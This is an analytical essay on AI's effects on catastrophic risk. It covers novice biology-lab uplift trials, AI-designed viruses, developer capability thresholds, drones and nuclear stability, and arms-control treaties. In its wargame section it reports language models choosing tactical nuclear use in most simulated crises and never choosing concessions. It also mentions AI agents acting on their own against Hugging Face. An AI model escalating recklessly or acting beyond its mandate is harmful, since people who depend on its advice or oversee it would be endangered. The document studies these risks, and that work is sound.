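In a hypothetical case, 1,000 untrained people try to cause a disaster, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding, and 10 expert teams try, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance. Each group produces 0.01 expected disasters, for a total of 0.02. A tool that makes the untrained people ten times as likely to succeed raises the total to 0.11. A tool that leaves everyone's chances unchanged but makes an expert team's success ten times as harmful raises the expected harm by the same amount. A study of novices can miss the second effect. It could easily miss the first too, because no trial of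 ordinary size could detect a change from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, which an intern at the Washington think tank wrote in 2026, compares a harmful outcome to a gate at the top of a ladder. The rungs are what a particular actor needs to get there, such as expertise, money, materials, equipment and staff. A state laboratory starts with most rungs in place, while a novice has few. AI can add rungs by supplying information or fixing mistakes. In this framework, a capability is dangerous when it weakens a real constraint on a credible route to harm, so the same model can be nearly harmless in one person's hands and dangerous in another's.

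CSIS specifies that the height of the gate represents difficulty, not the severity of the outcome. The picture therefore works well for asking who can cause a known kind of harm, but asking whether experts could do something worse requires imagining a new gate. The picture also makes the rungs look interchangeable, although a person with nine of the ten things needed may still be unable to do anything.

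### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence about novices comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, the researchers gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts. They wanted to measure uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a task compared with the best alternative. All participants could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions.

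The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the only virus they made was harmless. The first task tested basic measuring skill, and the last checked results. The main outcome was whether a participant completed the three core tasks in between. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to use.

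Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the models could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a moderate effect, a doubling of the odds of success. They had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it.

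The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Even there, the difference in success rates was not significant by the usual standard (P = 0.059), on a test that looked only for improvement. It was significant among participants who attended nearly every session, but leaving out the dropouts weakens the protection of random assignment. When Hong and colleagues broke the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21.

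Experts and practised forecasters had expected a much bigger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 of them before the results were known. The median forecast was 12 per cent without AI and 27 per cent with it. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30 and 40 per cent.

### Why uplift per task can mislead

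Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

A factor of 1.4 sounds modest, but a weapon takes many steps. If success on one step says nothing about success on the next, as the sum for the 32-step network attack assumed, the uplift multiplies from step to step:

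1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 = 5.4

A fivefold uplift inferred from the trial would be very uncertain, because the uncertainty compounds along with the estimate. Raising the ends of the interval to the fifth power gives a range from about 0.2 to over 100, so AI might make success anywhere from five times less likely to more than a hundred times more likely. Even that range holds only if the unknown true factor is the same for every task.

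The independence assumption is also wrong for this trial. Some tasks were open only to people who had completed earlier ones, and a careful, patient person will tend to do well at all of them. Two tasks are enough to show how much this matters. Suppose that AI raises the success rate on each from 50 to 70 per cent, a factor of 1.4:

- If success on the two tasks is independent, the share of people who complete both rises from 25 to 49 per cent, a factor of almost 2.
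- If the same people always pass both, it rises from 50 to 70 per cent, and the factor stays at 1.4.
- If half the people could pass both without AI, and AI gets a fifth of the group through only the first task and a different fifth through only the second, the share who complete both stays at 50 per cent.

All three cases have the same uplift per task. Uplift in growing cells is also limited, since more than half the internet group managed it and no tool could double that rate.

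Compounding a factor of 1.4 across the three core tasks gives 2.7. Hong and colleagues' model, which allows for differences in ability between participants, gives 1.32 for that sequence (0.69 to 2.35), and the measured result was no gain. Claims about AI's effect on a whole project therefore need to be tested by measuring the whole project, though these results don't prove that AI is useless over a long one.

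### What held the novices back

A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

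Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, think this explanation is too broad. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they place skills on a scale from manual techniques, which a beginner can learn in days or weeks, to diagnosing unfamiliar failures, which takes years to learn. They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier but argue that inexperience with equipment is a weak one. The trial gives them some support, since growing cells was supposed to be hard for beginners and over half managed it without AI. The trial could not test their further claim that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills.

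The other explanation is that the models gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examines the participants' chat logs and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Before doing any bench work, participants had to choose the right genetic material and the right way to combine it, which they could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had ordered several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

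| AI group, one core task | People |
|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Ordered materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used the right approach | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Among people with a workable plan, 41 per cent succeeded at the hands-on part, rather than the 21 per cent that the original count implied. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and done equally well, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is generous, because the people who chose correctly were probably more able in other ways too.

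Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions. This makes the trial a weaker guide to current models. However, better advice would not fix the remaining failures at the bench, and no published trial shows how many novices would now finish.

### Since the trial

No later trial of comparable size has reported results. The non-profit that ran the first trial expects data from a new study of novices in 2026, according to *Active Site*, a page about the group by the research programme MATS. When Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters about a repeat with 2026 models, the median forecast was that 7 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. The same forecasters had overestimated the first result and may have overcorrected.

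Newer studies mostly test work done on a computer, where the gains are much larger. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI beat novices with only the internet, and on some tests beat experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as the internet-only group. On one test, a set of hard troubleshooting questions in virology, experts scored 22 per cent on average and novices with AI scored 28 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored between 55 and 61 per cent with no human involved, about twice the score of novices with AI.

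That gap could close without any improvement in the models if people became better at using them. In reflections published by METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors suspects that trials like this one may underestimate what the models can do because participants don't use them well enough. For example, two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. But Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier users did better at growing cells, and the co-author does not claim to know whether such trials underestimate or overestimate the models' abilities.

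AI agents can also take over some of the work a novice would get wrong. *ABC-Bench* (2026) reports that leading agents match or exceed experts on tasks that combine biology with software, and that one model wrote instructions that a laboratory robot carried out successfully. The robot result is a single demonstration of a routine procedure, in a laboratory that already had the robot. It is still relevant to tacit knowledge, because a robot can replace some of the manual skill that a novice lacks.

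Agents are less reliable with specialised tools. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026) tested them on protein-design software and found that they were good at finding information and choosing a tool, but worse at tasks that combined theory with tool use. People who already knew the software did best at running it.

Models are also poor at identifying when an experiment is necessary. *SciPredict* (2026) asked models and human experts to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models were right 14 to 26 per cent of the time and the experts about 20 per cent. The experts, however, knew which of their predictions to trust. They were right about 80 per cent of the time on the questions they considered most predictable and about 5 per cent on the least, whereas the models were right about 20 per cent of the time regardless of their confidence. Someone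 who relied on a model would still have to test nearly everything, because its confidence would not usefully indicate which advice was wrong.

### What experts could do with new designs

The work on novices is of little help in judging the worst harm that experts could cause. The best-known warning about that harm predates ChatGPT. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, of a small American drug-discovery company, and three colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*. The company's software designed molecules that might work as medicines and marked down any that it predicted would be toxic. For a conference on security, they reversed that rule to favour toxicity. Within hours the software had proposed tens of thousands of molecules, some known weapons and others apparently new.

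The researchers showed that a safety filter can also be used to find harmful molecules, and that reversing it takes little effort for people who already have the software and the training. They made none of the molecules, which may be impossible to make or may not behave as predicted, so the study is weak evidence about how close anyone was to a new weapon.

In the nearest equivalent in biology, the researchers also built and tested what they had designed. *Scientists use AI to design new viruses for the first time* (Ozkan, 2026) describes how a team from Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models trained on genetic sequences to design viruses that infect bacteria. The team made nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. Some of those killed bacteria better than natural viruses do. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics.

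It is unclear how new the designs were. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a blogger with academic training in these viruses, compares the work to training a model on thousands of poems, including 134 copies of a single one, and then asking for a poem with that one's plot and opening line. On that view, the model had learned to produce variations on something well represented in its training data. Even so, about one design in twenty worked. That rate was high enough for experts with a laboratory, who could discard the failures, but a novice could not have done any of the work.

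Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited net effect on biological risk and worries more about specialised models of this kind. A Greek account of a *New York Times* analysis, published by enikos.gr, also reports that Anthropic had recently received questions about pathogens that appeared to come from foreign state laboratories. Under CSIS's framework, such laboratories would already have most of the capabilities needed for catastrophic use.

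### Anthropic's two levels

Anthropic's capability thresholds roughly follow the distinction between enabling more people to cause harm and enabling worse harm. CB-1 covers significant help with known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. In 2026 the company judged that its most capable models had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concludes that it falls short of CB-2.

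This differs from the result of a trial in which AI users did slightly worse than everyone else, partly because Anthropic was judging models a year newer. It also differs because researchers report an effect only if the data show one, while a developer may add safeguards because it cannot rule one out. A trial too small to detect a doubling of the odds gives a developer little reassurance. Hindustan Times reports that by 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all tightened their precautions because they could not rule out an effect.

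The users also differ. "Well-resourced threat actors" have laboratory experience, and a model could help a competent team a great deal without enabling a single novice to complete the core tasks. METR notes that trials with expert teams would be much harder to run, since experts are harder to recruit and success at something new is harder to define.

Anthropic defined both levels and judged its own models against them. Reaching a level brings obligations that a company might prefer to avoid, as with OpenAI's decision to rate Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. Anthropic's admission that its models had reached CB-1 is therefore more convincing than its finding that they had not reached CB-2. That finding could well be correct, but outsiders have much less to check it against, because a realistic test of help with novel weapons would itself be dangerous.

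### Medicine, defence and what software leaves undone

The same abilities have begun to produce medical results. *Researchers Are Using AI to Create Vaccines—and It's Working* (Cara, June 2026) describes a vaccine that scientists at the University of Cambridge used AI to design against a whole family of coronaviruses. In a first trial on healthy volunteers, it appeared safe and produced an immune response to several of these viruses. Such a trial does not show whether a vaccine prevents disease, so larger ones are needed.

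A model may design a vaccine candidate in days, but testing it on people and manufacturing it still take far longer, just as AI speeds up writing a software patch more than installing it. Physical constraints slow defenders as well as attackers, and defenders must also meet safety standards that attackers can ignore. But defenders can work openly, with legal supplies, trained staff and public money. Britain is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up the search for medicines and to keep AI from helping anyone build a weapon. According to the Hindustan Times article *Silicon meets DNA*, the lab will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

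An attacker also has to get materials, equip a laboratory, test the product and spread it without being arrested along the way, and software does not do these things. The trial deliberately left out the first two steps by giving participants everything they needed. Its success rates therefore do not show how many people could have obtained the materials and equipment on their own.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists. Its chemical attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995 killed 13 people and injured thousands, but its attempts at biological weapons failed. In the argument over AI assistance, one side can cite this case as evidence that resources and intent were not enough, and the other can reply that a reliable adviser might have helped this sort of group the most.

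Governments can directly strengthen some of the physical barriers. Companies that make synthetic DNA can check who is ordering it and what the sequence would do. CSIS complains that an update to the American screening framework was overdue, though Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* has since listed a *Science* report that the United States has imposed new rules on such orders. AI companies offer tiered access, which gives verified researchers abilities that the public version of a model lacks. Screening has the advantage of working whichever model a person used, including one with no safeguards.

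AI agents acted on their own against Hugging Face, but there is no public evidence that one has independently started a biological weapons project or obtained materials for one, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*.

Estimates of how much any of this changes the risk of a disaster rest on judgement. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median forecaster put the chance of a very large human-caused outbreak in 2028, accidental or deliberate, at 0.3 per cent before seeing the trial's results and 0.2 per cent afterwards. When asked to imagine a future trial in which 25 per cent of novices succeeded with AI and 5 per cent without it, the median forecaster put the chance at 0.7 per cent. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory would therefore only about double the forecasters' initial estimate, presumably because they think most of the obstacles a skilled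 person would face in causing an outbreak lie outside the laboratory tasks.

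## Military AI, cheaper force and faster decisions

Armed forces use AI mostly for ordinary work, such as flying patrols, sorting satellite images and preparing options for commanders. This work can still affect when governments fight and whether a fight turns nuclear. A government may send a drone where it would not risk a pilot. Better surveillance may expose the missiles a rival needs to retaliate, and a program that drafts options for a commander may include a nuclear strike among them.

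### Losing a drone instead of a crew

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether losing a drone provokes a smaller response than losing a crew. National security professionals played through a crisis in which an opponent shot down an American military aircraft. Lin-Greenberg told randomly chosen teams that the aircraft was a drone and the others that it had people on board. The games were otherwise nearly identical and ran at the same time, as he explained in War on the Rocks.

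*The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg, reports that in wargames with senior officers, no team proposed retaliatory strikes for the loss of a drone, while every team did for the loss of a crewed aircraft. One participant explained, "If they shot our service members, we retaliate." Lin-Greenberg also ran a survey experiment to validate the wargame findings.

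A real case partly fits. On 20 June 2019, when relations were already tense, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk, a large and expensive surveillance drone. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) attributes the lack of a wider war to the United States having lost equipment and not a person. President Trump approved strikes on Iran, then called them off and said they would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. His initial approval differs from the choices of Lin-Greenberg's drone teams, none of which proposed such strikes.

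### More incidents, each less dangerous

Lin-Greenberg expects drones to have the opposite effect on the initial decision to use force. Leaders who do not risk a crew are more willing to start a confrontation, so conflicts become more frequent but less intense. His 2025 book, quoted in the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, describes drones as creating "new rungs on the escalation ladder". A government that once had to choose between protesting and endangering a pilot can now use a drone as an intermediate response.

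Whether replacing crewed patrols with drones raises the risk of war depends on how many extra incidents follow. Suppose a country's crewed patrols lead to two shootdowns a decade, each with a 10 per cent chance of starting a wider war. The expected number of wars is 0.2 a decade. If drones replace the patrols and opponents shoot down ten a decade, each with a 1 per cent chance of starting a war, the expected number falls to 0.1. With thirty shootdowns, it would rise to 0.3.

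The expected number would also be 0.3 if the country lost ten drones but kept flying its crewed patrols. Lin-Greenberg's theory, as stated in his earlier paper *Game of Drones*, concerns drones that replace crewed aircraft. A drone sent where no crewed aircraft would have gone adds a small risk without removing the larger risk of a crewed flight.

The wargames measured reactions to a single shootdown, so they don't show how many shootdowns would occur. The owner's restraint may increase that number, because an opponent who expects no retaliation has less reason not to shoot.

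The restraint also depends on how much harm the drones do to the other side. Ukraine risked no pilots when its drones destroyed Russian bombers in 2025, but that gave Russia no reason to treat the attack as minor. Lin-Greenberg's finding therefore applies most strongly to surveillance drones, and less to armed drones that kill people or damage something valuable.

### Finding missiles and submarines

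Countries protect their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, mainly by moving missiles on trucks and hiding others in submarines. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how AI might expose both. Drones could watch the trucks for long periods, and software could combine their reports with other intelligence almost as fast as it arrived. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect passing submarines. The American research programme Task Force Ocean has sought to train AI to track better than people do.

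The same software has many routine uses, including tracking ships and studying the ocean. It becomes a threat to nuclear forces when an attacker can combine it with fast, accurate weapons.

Horowitz doubts that such an attack would work. A truck that has been located can move before a missile arrives. At 40 kilometres an hour, it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after half an hour, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. If the missile arrives in ten minutes, the area shrinks to about 140 square kilometres, so faster weapons can matter as much as better tracking. An attacker would have to follow every truck at once across a large country and send each new position to the weapons, while the owner tried to hide the trucks.

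Destroying most of the missiles is not enough. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that a country has 20 mobile launchers and that an attacker's success against one does not affect its chance of success against another.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all 20 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 36% | 1 |
| 99% | 82% | 0.2 |

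Even at 95 per cent, the attacker would probably face nuclear retaliation. The attacker's odds would be better if a single weakness, such as a broken code, exposed all the launchers at once.

Underwater drones that search for submarines have to be quiet and stay at sea for a long time, but they are small and carry little power. Radio signals travel badly through seawater, so a drone that finds a submarine may struggle to report it. British and Chinese submarines have to pass through known narrow waters, but Horowitz thinks monitoring even these would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve along with AI.

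### When a false belief is enough

A system for tracking a rival's launchers could lead to war even if it does not work. Leaders who wrongly believe they can find all the launchers may attack, and discover their mistake when the rival fires back with those that survive. The rival may also overestimate how well its launchers can be tracked. It might then use its weapons early, or allow local commanders to launch them if they lose contact with the capital.

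These mistakes are hard to correct because a country that can track submarines will keep its methods secret, and one that can't has no convincing way to prove that it can't. Even a government that knows its own missiles are safe has to worry that its enemy thinks they are vulnerable.

Kroenig and Massa's objection to "use it or lose it" applies here too, because a frightened government could move its missiles or build more of them instead of firing. The wargame about hacking nuclear command suggests that an attacker's misplaced confidence is more dangerous than the target's fear, although its players did not face an enemy closing in on their last missiles.

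### Confidence in retaliation and the appeal of automation

Horowitz argues that the effect of AI on stability depends mainly on how confident nuclear-armed states already are that they could retaliate. A state with well-hidden submarines gains little from handing decisions to fast but unreliable software, but a state that fears losing its weapons or its leaders in the first minutes of a war may think the risk is worth taking. He suggests this is one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for using AI in the core of the nuclear system, and that North Korea, or even Pakistan, might find automation more tempting.

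If he is right, better tracking by one country, or just a rumour of it, would weaken a rival's confidence, and the rival might respond by automating some of the human checks on its own weapons. The first country would then be in more danger from an accident, even if it never planned to attack.

Horowitz calls the evidence about AI in nuclear systems too thin for a strong empirical claim in either direction. Russia has weaker conventional forces than the United States and may expect to rely on nuclear weapons sooner, which could also explain the interest it has shown in uncrewed nuclear weapons. Authoritarian rulers may prefer machines because they do not trust their own soldiers.

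He also expects the danger to change over time. People tend to trust a new technology too much. After some failures they may trust it too little, even as it improves, and their expectations come to match its performance only with experience. A nuclear power that adopts AI during the early enthusiasm is therefore more likely to depend on it for something it cannot do. Training could help, since Horowitz and a colleague found that people with a little knowledge of AI were especially prone to overconfidence.

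### Better warning and faster war

AI could also help stabilize a crisis by giving leaders more time. Suppose a missile arrives 25 minutes after launch and officers need 10 minutes to decide whether the warning is real. If software cut that to 4 minutes, the leader would have 21 minutes to think instead of 15. Horowitz argues that the extra time could reduce the pressure to act on a false warning, and that algorithms may avoid some mistakes made by tired or poorly trained people.

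The best-known false alarm shows why speed alone is not enough. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American nuclear attack, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported it as a malfunction. An officer with a faster and usually reliable system might be less willing to doubt it. Developers would also have to train the system largely on simulated attacks, because there is no large collection of real ones.

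Uncrewed submarines or bombers could also add to stability, because a country with only a few nuclear weapons might feel safer if it could keep some of them at sea or in the air for months. But there would be no crew to notice a fault or question an order. The general in charge of the US bomber force said in 2016 that he wanted a crew in the B-21, the new US nuclear bomber, for similar reasons.

Faster conventional war could take away the extra time that better warning provides. If leaders fear that an enemy using AI could defeat them within hours, they may prepare to launch as soon as they receive a warning, or give commanders launch authority in advance. Horowitz replies that nuclear war plans already account for rapid conventional defeat, but he accepts that this is less reassuring when nuclear and conventional forces share command systems.

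### Language models as leaders in a crisis

According to Fujimoto and Benz, the Pentagon's strategy for linking its sensors and commanders uses AI to help interpret incoming information, and one of its aims is to include nuclear command and communications. A language model that summarises reports or compares options could therefore influence a nuclear decision without having any authority to make it.

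Stanford HAI's *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024) reported that all five models tested in simulated conflicts escalated in ways that were hard to predict. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models in longer games. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

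In every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted what the other would do. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and neither model saw the other's choice before making its own.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in all but one of the games (95 per cent). Threats of strategic nuclear attack appeared in 76 per cent, and three games reached full strategic nuclear war. The models never chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting line, which they chose about 7 per cent of the time.

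In the simulations, nuclear threats and attacks seldom made the other side back down. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) and King's College London's *Shall we play a game* both report that opponents de-escalated 25 per cent of the time after nuclear use. In the paper, that figure also covers alerts and threats, and the rate after actual use was 18 per cent.

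The game's rules help to explain the results because they rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. Restraint could therefore succeed only if the opponent was restrained too. GPT-5.2 was restrained in its four open-ended games against other models and lost them all.

Payne also included accidents. Whenever a model took a nuclear action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with a more severe one, and only that model knew it was a mistake. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents never made an action milder, and that Payne's totals count them as the models' behaviour. Two of the three strategic nuclear wars were accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in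 one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose strategic nuclear war deliberately. The objection is fair about the most extreme outcomes, but the accidents do little to explain why tactical use was so common.

### How much the question changes the answer

Payne's percentages imply that GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in one of its four open-ended games against other models and in all eight of its games with a deadline. A split that extreme would occur by chance only about one time in 55 if the deadline made no difference. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, including threats to a government's survival, so Payne cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

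*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested sensitivity to wording more directly. Researchers from CSIS and the company Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight American and Chinese models to choose from a fixed list of responses. They varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. Each model answered every version five times, with the options in random order, producing about 380,000 answers.

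| | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 8 |
| Task | Games between two models, about 16 turns each | Separate multiple-choice questions |
| Nuclear use | 95% of games | Under 2% of each model's answers on escalation |
| Nuclear threats | Nuclear signalling in every game | 8% to 22% of answers on escalation, depending on the model |

Part of the difference comes from counting games rather than decisions. Payne's games had about 31 decisions each across both sides. If each decision had an independent 10 per cent chance of nuclear use, 96 per cent of games would include it. On the same assumption, even a model that chose nuclear use only 1.9 per cent of the time, the highest rate in the benchmark, would do so at least once in about 45 per cent of games of that length.

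How often a model uses nuclear weapons also depends on the setting. GPT-5.2 used them in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's study but chose them in less than 2 per cent of its answers on escalation in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. Claude Sonnet 4 used them in 86 per cent of its games in Payne's study, while the later Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose them in the benchmark. These rates depend on the rules, the choices on offer and the length of the crisis, so none of them measures a model's true willingness to use nuclear weapons.

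In the benchmark, changing the country that the models advised had a larger effect than adding pressure. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this difference could be sensible, since countries have different policies and the models often cited them. Adding sentences that said the state's survival was in danger and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM.

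Models also sometimes changed their answers when asked the same question again. A model's five answers all agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, and for 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Gemini was the most consistent model but also chose nuclear use most often.

### From a model's play to an officer's decision

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) reply that games between language models provide evidence about language models, not about how people behave in a nuclear crisis. Reddie helped run SIGNAL, the game with tailored nuclear weapons, and he and Panda value wargames for what they reveal about human judgement. They think models could help write scenarios, challenge players' assumptions and analyse the notes afterwards.

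They also offer an explanation for the models' aggression. Published writing on nuclear strategy is full of threats and shows of resolve, and contains less about accepting defeat or ending a nuclear war. To maintain deterrence, governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, while their private doubts seldom reach the public texts that models learn from. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing a model's training data and repeating the games.

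Humans can play aggressively too. Human players used nuclear weapons in most SIGNAL games, though few teams did so in the wargame about hacking. These comparisons with AI models are loose because the games had different rules. An earlier US–China wargame, cited by Jensen and colleagues, allows a closer comparison because models and national security experts faced the same crisis. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, though the game had no nuclear options.

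For an officer with a model as an adviser, what matters is how often its advice changes the decision:

added chance of a nuclear threat = chance that the model recommends one × chance that the advice persuades an officer who would not have made one

GLM recommended nuclear threats in 22 per cent of its answers on escalation. Such advice would add about 1 percentage point to the chance of a threat if it persuaded one officer in twenty, and 11 points if it persuaded half. Advice can also restrain people, and Gemini recommended no escalation in 58 per cent of its answers. Neither study measured how often officers follow a model's advice.

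Research on other automated systems suggests that people can follow their advice too readily. Horowitz cites experiments in which people monitoring a system did worse with a very reliable but imperfect aid than without one. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and followed its advice even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. In 2003, misplaced trust in the Patriot air-defence system's identification of aircraft contributed to attacks on friendly forces. An officer under pressure might also repeat a question until the model gave the answer he wanted. The benchmark suggests this could often work.

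Both studies used models that their developers have since replaced. Newer models may be more restrained, but results vary so much with the setting that an armed force would still have to test the version it planned to use, with its own instructions and data.

### Promises of human control

By August 2026, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had said in some form that humans would remain in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Jensen and colleagues. The seven are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan; Israel and North Korea had not said so. Britain, France and the United States made their commitment in a joint paper in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on the principle in November 2024.

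Most of the dangers in the simulations could arise without anyone breaking these promises. A president who orders a strike after reading a model's mistaken assessment is still in control of the decision. In its 2022 nuclear review, the United States went beyond the launch order and promised a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Even under that promise, a person could approve a summary without checking the reports behind it.

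It is also unclear how much human control is enough. Most accounts of Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system, say that if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the military leadership, it would give local commanders the authority to launch. A person would still have made the final decision, but only because a machine had concluded that the war had begun.

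## Rules that separate ordinary from severe use

A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons leaves open what the human must do and how another government could check that the promise is kept. Governments have faced both questions when writing treaties and export laws for technologies that have no natural gap between ordinary and severe use. They have drawn the line in four ways.

| Line drawn by | Example | What must be checked | Usual evasion |
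|---|---|---|---|
| Object | INF Treaty, 1987 | Whether a banned missile exists, and its range | Understate the range |
| Visible difference | SALT II, 1979 | Features that satellites can photograph | Change the feature back |
| Purpose | Biological and chemical weapons conventions | What the owner intends | Claim a peaceful purpose |
| User | Export licences | Who ends up with the goods | Buy through someone else |

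### Banning an object

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* notes that the ban covered both nuclear and conventional warheads, but not missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Because the ban did not depend on the warhead, an inspector who found a banned missile did not have to work out what it carried. If the Oreshnik's range is intermediate, as most analysts think, the treaty would have banned it.

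A complete ban is also easier to check than a limit. A government checking a limit of 100 missiles has to count all of its rival's missiles, but under a ban it only has to find one to know that the rival has broken it. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that the United States eliminated 846 systems and the Soviet Union 1,846, with satellites and five kinds of on-site inspection to confirm it. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) records that all declared systems were gone by the end of May 1991 and that inspections continued for another ten years.

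The treaty's weak point was its range limit, because nobody can tell a missile's range by looking at it parked. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a cruise missile, the 9M729. American intelligence officials later said Russia had first tested it to well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested it to less than 500 kilometres from a mobile launcher. Each test might have looked legal on its own, but together they suggested that Russia had a mobile missile with a forbidden range. Russia said the missile's range was below the limit.

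Russia had its own complaints, including one about armed drones. The treaty's text, which the Reagan Library publishes, applies to a ground-launched cruise missile that is "a weapon-delivery vehicle". Russia argued that an armed drone fits this description, and the United States replied that drones, unlike missiles, return from their missions. Negotiators in 1987 had no reason to settle the point. Any rule that names an object will eventually have to be applied to one that its drafters did not foresee.

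The United States left the treaty in August 2019. Six years later Russia announced that it no longer felt bound by its own moratorium on deploying such missiles. The ban had still removed a class of weapons and kept it out of Europe for most of three decades, a better record than most arms agreements have.

### Making the difference visible

Observers cannot reliably deduce a cruise missile's range or warhead from its appearance, its test flights or the aircraft that carries it. SALT II, the 1979 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear forces, therefore counted the aircraft. The treaty text, published by The American Presidency Project as *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, lists each side's heavy bombers by type and adds any type equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres.

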